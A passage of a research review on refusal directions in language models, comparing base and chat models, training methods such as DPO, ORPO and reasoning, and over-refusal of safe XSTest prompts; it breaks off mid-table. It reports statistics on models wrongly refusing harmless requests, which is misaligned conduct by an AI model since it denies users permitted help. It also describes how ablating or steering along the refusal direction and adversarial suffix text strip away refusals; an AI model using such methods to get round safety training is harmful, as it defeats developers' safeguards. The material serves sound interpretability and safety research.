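Despite their name, refusal directions may represent harm, refusal or a mix of the two, since a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts can capture both. Selecting candidate directions by their effect on refusal doesn't separate harm from refusal, because a direction that represented only harm would also control refusal in a model that refuses whatever it judges harmful. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger".

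Gemma's description of yoga as potentially harmful is weak evidence for that reading, because Gemma may have been using its usual wording for refusals. With the same direction added, it also called a list of verbs illegal and unethical.

Some other observations suggest that the direction represents refusal rather than harmfulness. When asked which of five requests it should accept, Llama 3 8B rejected the same three with and without the direction, including one for Molotov cocktail instructions. This is a single example, and the model's reasons made little sense without the direction, but it evidently kept some ability to sort requests. In Qwen 1.8B, a string of nonsense text that makes the model comply with harmful requests also moved those requests along the direction to about where harmless ones lie, while random text of the same length did not. Either the nonsense text hid the harm from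 the model, or the direction tracks the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues note that earlier work had found a representation of harmfulness that such text barely changed, which favours the second explanation. Later work that separates a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction also favours it.

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the chat models' directions in four of the corresponding base models. They measured the cosine similarity between activations and the direction, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both base and chat models. They concluded that the representation exists before safety training, which repurposes it for refusal. But the harmless instructions again came from Alpaca, so the differences in sentence form that mislead probes could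 have contributed to the separation. The measurement also can't show whether the direction affects what a base model writes.

### Refusals by base models

Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models refuse some harmful requests, although Arditi and colleagues had assumed that they do not. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) later built on this result in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, formatting each as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. These rates are approximate, because small changes to the prompt can greatly alter a base model's output and the scoring only checked for common refusal phrases at the start of the answer.

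Kissane and colleagues then computed refusal directions in both versions of each model and applied them to the base version. Adding either direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, ablation nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. The researchers concluded that, in these two models, chat training strengthens a mechanism that pretraining has already produced.

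LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Its base version refused about half of the harmful requests, often bluntly, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model said it did not understand the request or could not do the task. Ablation did not stop the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, ablating its own direction stopped refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not.

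Base models can also refuse selectively. In Du and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, but the harmless requests were ordinary Alpaca instructions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measured refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, which sound more alarming. Among the base models, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of these prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.0% and Qwen3 8B refused 17.2%. Some over-refusal can therefore exist before a base model is trained to be a chat model.

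### Chatbot text in pretraining data

One objection is that these models may not be base models in the usual sense. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and newer pretraining data probably contain many of its answers, including refusals. Some developers also add similar material deliberately. The report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that include instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content, which may have left few examples of anyone complying with a harmful request. If the objection is right, Kissane and colleagues measured a weaker form of refusal training.

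LLaMA 1 is the main counterexample to the claim that base models learn to refuse from chatbot text, because its web data predate ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, whose public pretraining data also predate ChatGPT, refused 13% in a plain dialogue format. It refused all of them when the prompt opened with Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were incompetent. A model can produce such refusals without training on chatbot text, since people often write online that they can't help because they don't know how, and a model continuing a dialogue with an assistant will predict a plausible assistant reply.

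The counterexamples show that a base model can learn to refuse without chatbot text, but not that it refuses for the same reason as a chat model. A model that says it doesn't know how to do something harmful may not have recognised the harm, yet keyword scoring can count its answer as a refusal. Contamination could still explain why the refusals of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 resembled those of their chat versions, and why the same directions controlled both. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference instead.

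Pretraining data can also have an effect on refusal that appears only in later stages of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that had received different data late in pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, their refusal rates on harmful prompts were close, and none differed significantly from the version labelled "safety". After the same preference optimisation, they diverged, and the "safety" version refused most consistently.

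### Directions from base models in chat models

Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer, from base to chat. They first examined truthfulness, defining its direction as the difference in mean activations between true and false statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truthfulness directions of the base and chat models had a high cosine similarity. Probes fitted on the base model classified statements in the chat model with 81% to 99% accuracy across six topics, compared with 82% to 99% for the chat model's own probes. Steering the chat model with the base model's direction flipped its true-or-false answers about as well as steering it with its own.

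Du and colleagues describe the cosine similarity between the base model's refusal direction and those of the trained models as very low. The truthfulness result, by comparison, shows that training does not disrupt every direction in the model. The next table gives the transfer results, with 100 test prompts of each kind. Other researchers made the Tulu model separately from the Llama 3.1 base model, using only supervised fine-tuning.

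| Refusal rate of the trained model (%) | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: own direction removed | Harmful: base direction removed | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
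| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had little effect. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that transfer from base to chat is limited. Their conclusion is too broad, because in Qwen removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction did.

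The low cosine in Llama may partly reflect where the researchers measured each direction. They chose the most effective token position for each model separately, which was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the Tulu model and the last in the chat model. Directions from different positions could differ even if training had changed nothing. Token position can't be the whole explanation, because both Gemma directions came from the same layer and the last position, and transfer still mostly failed.

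The base model's direction may also have been a poor one. Removing it from the Llama base model lowered that model's refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, and adding it made the model refuse 59% of harmless requests. A direction that barely controls refusal in the model it came from is unlikely to control it in another, so part of the failure may be weak evidence of what training changed.

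Refusal directions transfer well between some models that have both had refusal training. Adding the Tulu model's direction made the Llama chat model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. Separately training two models from the same base apparently produced similar mechanisms for refusal.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, locates the change more precisely by following OLMo 2 1B through its training stages. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and ablating its refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and ablating the direction suppressed refusals, though it worked better after the later stages. The directions from supervised fine-tuning onwards all pointed nearly the same way as the final model's. Pace and colleagues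 likewise found that supervised fine-tuning changed the harmfulness directions of Olmo 3 more than any other step. Neither comparison separates the effect of refusal examples from that of the rest of the fine-tuning data.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' results mostly agree, although Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens an existing mechanism and Du and colleagues conclude that it changes the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues' main evidence is that directions from chat models work in base models, while Du and colleagues show that directions from base models work poorly in chat models. When Kissane and colleagues tried a base direction in a chat model, Vicuna, ablating it also failed.

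A small example shows how transfer can work in only one direction. Suppose a model's state just before it answers consists of two numbers, one for how harmful the request is and one for how strongly the model leans towards refusing. The base and chat models both refuse when the second number exceeds 1. Harmless requests average (0, 0) in both. Harmful requests average (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 3) in the chat model.

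The refusal directions are then (1, 0) for the base model and (1, 3) for the chat model, with a cosine similarity of 0.32. Adding the chat model's direction to a harmless request makes both models refuse, but adding the base model's direction makes neither refuse. Removing the base model's direction from a harmful request in the chat model leaves (0, 3), which the model still refuses, whereas removing the chat model's direction leaves (0, 0), which it does not refuse. This asymmetry appears even though training did not change the harm number. Training only made harmful requests raise a second number, which pushes the model towards declining and which the base model could already act on.

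Kissane and colleagues infer that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 use the same mechanism, but if that were fully true, removing the base model's direction should have stopped more of the chat model's refusals. If the mechanism is shared, refusal directions should transfer both from base to chat and from chat to base, and only Qwen comes close to that.

Arditi and colleagues' measurements on base models are also somewhat at odds with the low cosine in Llama. If, in the base model, harmful requests lie further along the chat model's direction than harmless ones, the base model's own difference in means must have a positive component along that direction. The cosine can still be low if the difference has much larger components in other directions, such as those for vocabulary and topic. Different token positions and prompt formats could also explain part of the discrepancy.

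### What a changed direction implies for benign prompts

If training had also doubled the harm number, so that harmful requests averaged (2, 3) in the example's chat model, every transfer result would have been the same. Transfer experiments can therefore show that training changed how a model gets from a request to a refusal, but not whether it also changed how the model interprets the request.

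They are even less informative about the Python question, because refusal directions are computed from averages over clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, and a benign ambiguous prompt belongs to neither group. The chat model might represent the question as (0.2, 0.5) and answer it, as (0.2, 1.5) and refuse it with the same low harm number, or as (0.8, 1.5), having come to treat it as harmful. The refusal direction would be (1, 3) in all three cases. Researchers have to measure the representations of the wrongly refused prompts themselves to tell these cases apart.

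Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's refusal direction can change with little increase in over-refusal. They trained three base models to refuse using three methods: plain imitation, imitation of answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and preference optimisation. In every model, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 0.4% to 36.0% with plain imitation and to 31.6% with preference optimisation, but only to 0.8% with reasoning. With reasoning, the rate was 42.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and 24.0% in Qwen3 8B. A changed direction alone therefore does not show that a model has begun to misread harmless prompts.

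### Steering away from refusal

Removing the refusal direction entirely would eliminate correct refusals along with false ones, so subtracting a smaller amount is more promising. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on the Gemma model they had trained with preference optimisation. At the strongest setting, the model refused 51 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, down from 79. Successful attacks among 250 adversarial harmful prompts rose only from 8 to 10, and accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed at 45%.

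If training had merely lowered the refusal threshold, we would expect roughly this pattern, with false refusals falling well before correct ones. But most of the false refusals remained. They may have needed a stronger push, or the model may have represented those prompts as more harmful, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Stronger pushes can also disrupt the model on harmless prompts. When Arditi and colleagues subtracted the full difference in means from Llama 3 8B, the model's prediction error on its own answers to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.441. Ablation raised it only to 0.213. Harmless prompts already lie low along the direction, so a large subtraction moves them to states the model does not normally produce.

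Developers who use steering should compute the direction in the model they want to fix, since one from the base model may have little effect. In OLMo 2, a direction from supervised fine-tuning would probably remain usable through the later training stages, but this evidence comes from a single small model. Leaving refusal examples out of chat training would not necessarily eliminate false refusals. If a base model already refuses safe prompts, as Qwen3 8B does, developers may need to add examples of answering such prompts to correct what the model learned in pretraining.

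## Controlled experiments that add refusal training to a model

Researchers can separate the effect of refusal examples from that of other chat training by adding refusal training to a model as a separate step and comparing the model before and after. They can also train several copies of one base model by different methods and see which copies refuse harmless prompts.

### A synthetic language of tasks and objects

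Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language so that they could decide which requests were unsafe. Its requests imitate ones like "design a bomb", which combine a task with an object. "Design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are both safe, so neither the task nor the object alone identifies an unsafe request. In the artificial language, a task is a symbol for a fixed rule that replaces each token with another, and an object is a string of 15 to 25 tokens produced by a grammar. Each request names two tasks, and the model must apply them to the string and write the result.

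The grammar produces two families of strings, one mostly safe and one mostly unsafe. Of the ten tasks in the refusal training data, two are safe with either family, two are unsafe with either, and six are safe only with the mostly safe family. Applying one of the two tasks that are safe with either family to a string from the mostly unsafe family corresponds to the prompt "provide the history of bombs".

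Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and about three million parameters to continue text in this language and to follow instructions. Refusal training came afterwards. The model learned to carry out safe requests as before and to answer unsafe ones with a single repeated token, which stood for a refusal. The researchers compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the correct output.
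- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the correct output relative to the wrong one, using the model from before this stage as the reference.
- Unlearning trains the model to imitate the correct output and also pushes it away from the wrong one.

All versions share the same pretraining and instruction training, so this design isolates the effect of refusal training better than comparing public base and chat models. But the artificial pretraining doesn't mark any combination as unsafe, so the model had to learn which requests were unsafe during the refusal stage. Real base models seem to have learned much of this already. The experiment therefore can't show whether refusal training distorts an existing understanding of harm.

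### Clusters, weight changes and sensitivity

Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token position separately. Jain and colleagues recorded the MLP activations and measured whether each input lay closer to the average safe input or the average unsafe one:

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ(unsafe)‖ − ‖a(x) − μ(safe)‖.

Here a(x) is the activation for input x, μ is a group's average activation, and the double bars denote distance. If the safe average is at (0, 0) and the unsafe average is at (4, 0), an input at (1, 0) has a τ of 2 and an input at (3, 0) has a τ of −2. The difference between the two groups' average τ measures how far apart the clusters are.

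Refusal training produced separate clusters of safe and unsafe inputs, with the greatest separation in the deep layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised fine-tuning did. Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed similar clusters, but other parts of chat training could have contributed to that result.

The clusters don't necessarily show that the model interprets unsafe inputs differently. τ is computed from activations averaged over positions from the last input token into the answer. A trained model gives the same refusal token for every unsafe input, so its deep-layer activations at those positions would probably cluster even if training hadn't changed how it interprets the input.

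To find what produced the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined the change in the MLP weights of the last two layers:

ΔW = W(after refusal training) − W(before).

The outputs of ΔW lay mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce. Even a random change would show this pattern, because the original matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can span at most a quarter of the available dimensions. A more useful comparison is with a control model that the researchers fine-tuned for ordinary instruction following, whose weight change lay much less outside the original range.

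At the last token before the answer, unsafe inputs strongly activated a few of ΔW's main directions, while ΔW had almost no effect on safe inputs. When the researchers added increasing amounts of ΔW to the original weights, the clusters moved further apart and the model still handled safe inputs well. Refusal training had evidently changed how the model responds mainly to unsafe inputs, rather than making it more likely to refuse every input.

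A weight change that has no effect on ordinary safe inputs could still affect ambiguous ones. Suppose ΔW outputs 3 times one component of the state, and the model refuses when this output exceeds 1.5. The output is 0 for an ordinary safe input with a component of 0, and 3 for an unsafe input with a component of 1. For a benign ambiguous prompt with a component of 0.6, the output is 1.8, so the model refuses the prompt even though training did not change its state on entering the layer. In the rule w·h(x) > t, this is a change in w if researchers read h before the layer and a change in h if they read it afterwards.

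Refusal training also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster, while the safe cluster kept roughly its original shape. After training, one direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. This direction describes how unsafe inputs differ from each other, so it is not necessarily the refusal direction, which separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. One possible explanation is that the model came to represent unsafe inputs mainly by how strongly they warranted refusal and discarded much of their other content.

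Finally, the researchers measured how much the score of the model's most likely next token changed when they altered the input slightly. Refusal training lowered this sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. The drop makes sense, since all unsafe inputs now lead to the same output. The rise might mean that a small change in wording more easily turns an answer into a refusal. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a shift towards refusal from a shift towards a different answer, so it is weak evidence about over-refusal.

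Jain and colleagues did not choose their safe inputs to be ambiguous. The Llama prompts were plain pairs such as "design" with "cycle" and "write" with "story". The artificial language has counterparts of "provide the history of bombs", but the model's accuracy on safe inputs as a whole was between 98.6% and 99.9%, so there was almost no over-refusal to study. This high accuracy shows that refusal training need not cause over-refusal when the training data cover safe and unsafe uses of the same tasks and objects. However, the test inputs came from the same grammar as the training data, which makes them more predictable than real users' prompts.

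### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment on three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and this time they did measure over-refusal. They trained one copy of each model with each of three methods. The first, plain imitation, used 16,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests, each with a suitable answer. The second, imitation with reasoning, used the same mix of prompts, but each answer began by explaining why the request was safe or harmful. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), trains a model to imitate the better of two answers while lowering the odds of the worse one.

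The next table shows how often each version refused XSTest's 250 safe prompts and how often it gave a harmful answer to prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The researchers used 60 StrongREJECT prompts in each of seven forms, one a direct request and the others disguised or reframed, for example as a role play.

| Rate (%) | Base | Plain imitation | Imitation with reasoning | ORPO |
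|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answers | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B: safe prompts refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B: harmful answers | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B: safe prompts refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 8B: harmful answers | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Plain imitation caused the most false refusals and still left the most harmful answers in all three models. The difference in false refusals between plain imitation and ORPO in Gemma is small enough to be due to chance, but most of the other differences in false refusals are large.

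These comparisons have three weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but the ORPO set contained 11,179 prompts drawn from BeaverTails and apparently no Alpaca prompts, so the ORPO and plain imitation versions differ in data as well as method. The researchers also switched on Qwen's thinking mode for the reasoning version only. Finally, they did not train a copy on the Alpaca prompts alone, so the jump from the base model to plain imitation includes the effect of learning to follow instructions.

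The researchers counted false refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". This method can count a helpful answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, and it can miss refusals in unusual words, which are more likely with base models. Llama Guard 3, the classifier that judged the harmful answers, gave very different figures for XSTest, such as 0.0% for Gemma after plain imitation, compared with 36.0% from the phrase search. The phrase search is the better measure of false refusals because Llama Guard 3 checks whether an answer is harmful, and a needless refusal isn't harmful. Borderline cases were also unstable. When the researchers ran the ORPO version of Gemma twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to an answer.

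### Reasoning before the answer

The reasoning method worked best in Gemma, which refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts and gave a harmful answer to 7.9% of the StrongREJECT prompts. In the examples Nguyen and colleagues print, this version of Gemma always reasons before responding. When asked where to buy a can of Coke, it reasons that the question is safe because it is a simple question about a common product.

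Llama often skipped this step. In the printed examples, it responds to a direct harmful request and a harmless question about dinner without any visible reasoning. This may explain why its rate of false refusals stayed at 42.8%, since a model can't use an assessment it hasn't written down to correct a mistaken refusal. But the researchers report that Qwen wrote out its reasoning for both harmful and harmless prompts, and it still refused 24.0% of the safe ones. The reasoning can also be wrong, as when Llama classified a disguised request for misinformation as safe because it asked for creative writing, and then complied.

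Gemma's result is useful for diagnosing false refusals because plain imitation and training with reasoning used the same base model and the same mix of prompts. Gemma refused 90 of the 250 safe prompts after plain imitation and two after training with reasoning. The base model probably had the information needed to recognise most of those 90 prompts as harmless, and plain imitation may have distorted that information or failed to connect it to the decision to refuse. Alternatively, Gemma may have learned new distinctions from the written explanations, which came from GPT-4o.

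### Refusal directions and layers

Nguyen and colleagues computed each version's refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. In Gemma, the three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21 of 42, and then the cosine similarity between plain imitation and ORPO fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the imitation and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. Convergence was weakest in Llama.

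Random variation doesn't explain most of these differences. When the researchers recomputed the directions from random samples of the prompts, the similarity usually stayed above 0.9, although it fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in Qwen's early and middle layers.

They also measured the distance between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer, relative to the average activation size. With plain imitation and ORPO, this distance peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and layers 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen, then declined. With reasoning, it rose gradually through the network. In Gemma, the distance after ORPO grew unusually large in the late layers.

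The rise may be gradual because a model that writes its reasoning first can begin its response the same way for both groups and decide later whether to refuse. A model that refuses immediately must decide by the end of the prompt, so its late layers have to separate the two groups there. If this explanation is right, reasoning training may have changed when the model decides whether to refuse more than how it reads the prompt.

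To find which layers affect refusal, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a harmful prompt but replaced its activations at one layer with those from a harmless prompt. They then measured how far the balance between refusing and complying moved:

effect = [L(patched) − L(harmful)] / [L(harmless) − L(harmful)],

where L is the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest complying token. An effect of 1 means that the patch made the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, and 0 means that the patch did nothing.

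The effect peaked in the late layers for every method and model. It was also positive at the first layer in nearly every version, which the researchers took as a sign that pretraining had already embedded concepts of harm. That inference is weak, because first-layer activations represent little more than the words themselves. Swapping them amounts to changing the prompt, which would affect refusal in almost any model.

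The parts of the model that mattered most for refusal also depended on the training method. In Llama, the part with the largest effect after plain imitation was an attention head, a unit that moves information between token positions, which worked against refusal. After reasoning training, it was an MLP in the last layers that promoted refusal. In Gemma, plain imitation and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over many parts. Training method therefore changes how a model produces refusals, but these measurements used clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine the model's states on the XSTest prompts that it wrongly refused.

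### Preference training on a model that already refuses

In many training pipelines, preference optimisation comes after supervised fine-tuning, when the model can already refuse. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied this later stage in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took a supervised fine-tuned version of each model and trained copies of it with standard DPO and several altered forms of DPO.

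One alteration, example filtering, removed the 5% of preference pairs that most clearly favoured compliance, meaning that the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Another, reward shaping, kept every pair but made the model learn more from pairs that favoured refusal and less from pairs that favoured compliance. The table below shows the average rate of harmful responses across several safety tests and the share of harmless requests from WildJailbreak, another test set, that the model did not comply with. The results for each alteration come from the best setting the researchers found, which may make the alterations look somewhat better than they are.

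| Rate (%) | Supervised | Standard DPO | DPO, examples filtered | DPO, reward shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmful responses | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests not met | 11.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B: harmful responses | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B: harmless requests not met | 10.4 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 19.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B: harmful responses | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
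| Olmo 3.1 32B: harmless requests not met | 10.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Tulu 3 70B: harmful responses | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B: harmless requests not met | 11.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 14.4 |

Standard DPO made all four models more permissive towards both harmful and harmless requests. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci, the preference dataset behind three of these models, contained pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Filtering out such pairs brought harmful responses back to the supervised model's level or below, while keeping part of the improvement on harmless requests.

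They then checked whether the training had replaced the refusal direction. For each version of the model, they computed a new direction at the last token before the answer, using 800 harmful and harmless prompts. On another 200 prompts, they steered the model with this new direction and with the original one from the supervised model. If only the new direction had worked, that would have meant training had rotated the refusal direction. If neither had worked, that would have meant the model no longer responded to steering along a single direction.

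In most cases, the original and new directions had similar effects. The exception was a form of DPO in which the researchers steered the model towards compliance while it trained on the preferred answers, hoping that it would learn to refuse more strongly to compensate. Afterwards, both directions were less effective at making that model comply.

Standard DPO thus reduced Llama's failures on harmless requests from 11.2% to 1.2% without replacing the direction that controlled refusal. This fits the results from OLMo 2, where the refusal direction changed little after supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that each method produces a different direction, because they trained every version from a base model, while Bhalla and colleagues started from models that already refused. Nguyen and colleagues also used a different test, comparing the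 angles between directions, and a direction can rotate noticeably and still steer the model well.

### Which part of the refusal rule changed

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, both reasoning and ORPO led to fewer false refusals and fewer harmful answers than plain imitation in all three models. Changing only the threshold t in the rule w·h(x) > t could not reduce both kinds of error. The two methods must therefore have improved how w·h(x) ranks harmless and harmful prompts, by changing h, w or both.

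Going from the base model to plain imitation seems to lower the threshold for refusing and make the models worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. If every StrongREJECT answer that was not harmful counts as a refusal, the signal detection criterion c fell by roughly 1.1 to 1.7, meaning the models refused much more readily. Sensitivity d′, which measures how well they separate the two kinds of prompt, fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 in Llama, from 2.1 to 0.9 in Gemma and from 1.4 to 1.1 in Qwen. These values are rough because base models often fail to give a harmful answer simply by rambling. The two test sets also differ in more than harm, since most of the StrongREJECT prompts were disguised.

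The steering results also suggest that the threshold is only part of the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the plain-imitation version of Qwen away from refusal, false refusals on XSTest fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but successful attacks on a sample of 250 adversarial harmful prompts rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. That is 49 fewer false refusals but 21 more harmful answers. With the same steering, the ORPO version of Gemma gave only two more harmful answers. For Qwen, many harmful prompts probably lay close to the threshold, mixed in with the harmless ones.

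Changed weights are a plausible explanation for the worse ordering. The plain-imitation data combined ordinary Alpaca instructions with prompts about harmful subjects, so a model could learn when to refuse largely from alarming words. That rule would add little to the training loss but would fail on XSTest. In the language Jain and colleagues used, the rule would fail during training, because six of the ten tasks are safe with one family of strings and unsafe with the other. Their model rarely over-refused. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the data matter.

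Gemma's result after reasoning training also favours changed weights, because it suggests the model could still recognise most of the harmless prompts when it had to assess them in writing. But plain imitation was a separate training run, and it might have changed how Gemma interpreted those prompts in a way that reasoning training did not. The changes in the late layers don't show which explanation is right, because any successful refusal training has to affect the layers that produce the answer.

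Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a harmfulness probe on each base model and applying it, unchanged, to the XSTest prompts in all nine trained versions. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues report such a test.

### Choosing a training method

Training a model simply to imitate refusals seems like a poor choice when the harmful and harmless training prompts differ obviously in wording. Adding harmless prompts with alarming words would probably help more than adding ordinary instructions, as the probe results also suggested. It is unclear how much of ORPO's advantage came from the method, and the model trained with it still refused about a third of XSTest's safe prompts, perhaps partly because its training data apparently lacked ordinary instructions.

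Reasoning before answering is the most promising of the three methods for reducing false refusals, but its benefit varied widely between models. It also makes answers longer and can affect other abilities. On 200 general knowledge questions, Gemma scored about 53% after plain imitation and 42% with reasoning, while Qwen scored about 59% and 64%. Llama often did not reason on short, direct requests, so developers who use this method should check whether their model does.

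Developers can check preference data for patterns they don't want a model to learn before training on it. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find which features distinguished preferred from rejected answers for each kind of prompt. This can show whether the preferred answers refuse unsafe requests or harmless requests for advice. Their predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58% of the variation in how the model's features changed after training, compared with 90% for predictions across the whole dataset. Such an audit is therefore more likely to catch a general increase in refusals than over-refusal on a narrow subject, which developers would still have to test for after training.

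## Readings at the end of the request and just before the answer

Training experiments can show which methods cause more false refusals, but not where in the model those refusals arise. To look for the source, researchers can record a chat model's internal states on harmless prompts that it refuses, both at the end of the request and just before the answer. If the states at the end of the request resemble those for harmful prompts, the model has probably misinterpreted the request. If they resemble those for harmless prompts, the error more likely occurs later, between interpretation and answer.

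### Four groups of prompts at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which covers chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens that normally follow the request are removed. Those tokens are the same for every request, so removing them takes away no information about what the user asked. This suggested that models sometimes form a refusal while processing the template.

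The researchers therefore compared the states at the request's last token with those at the template's last token. They used direct requests without any jailbreak techniques, and sorted them by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered served as reference groups. For each request that the model had handled wrongly, they measured which reference group its state was closer to. One form of the measure is

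s(x) = cos(h(x), μ(harmful and refused)) − cos(h(x), μ(harmless and answered)),

where h(x) is the state at a given layer and position, μ is a group's average state, and cos is the cosine similarity. A positive s means that the request looks more like the correctly refused ones.

| Requests handled wrongly | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
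| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |

States thus tended to group by the request's harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues also checked the remaining template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request. When they averaged over the middle layers, the request's last token was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell in the group matching their actual harmfulness in every model.

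The grouping at the template's last token is unsurprising, because the model has to begin either a refusal or an answer there, whatever its reason for doing so. Information about harm may still be present at that token, since s reflects whichever difference between the groups is larger. The grouping at the request's last token is more informative, because a request that the model is about to refuse doesn't have to look harmless there.

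Still, refusal training can move a request towards the harmful group even if the request remains closer to the harmless one. Suppose harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1 on the line between the two groups, and the model refuses anything above 0.25. If refusal training moves the Python question from 0.1 to 0.3, the model begins to refuse it, although it remains much closer to the harmless group. The results make it unlikely that models represent most wrongly refused requests as typical harmful ones, but a smaller shift could also lead to refusal.

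As with probes, sentence form could also contribute to the grouping if the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. The full stops in AdvBench are a particular concern because the request's last token may be a full stop.

### A question that separates harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the template's last token. The states there might still reflect harm, but by that point the model might have come to misclassify a harmless request as harmful. The request's state would then resemble those of harmful requests, and the refusal would result from this late error.

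The researchers used steering to test this explanation. Their harmfulness direction was the difference between the model's average states on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the request's last token. Their refusal direction came from the template's last token. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the directions' roles from refusal rates alone.

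The researchers then asked the models about the request instead of giving it to them directly, in a test they call the reply inversion task. The prompt stated what the user wanted, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In ordinary use, judging a request harmful and starting to refuse it both lead to negative words. In this test, judging it harmful should lead to "Certainly", while a push towards refusal favours "No". The researchers' conference slides give these examples.

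| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Answer after steering with the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
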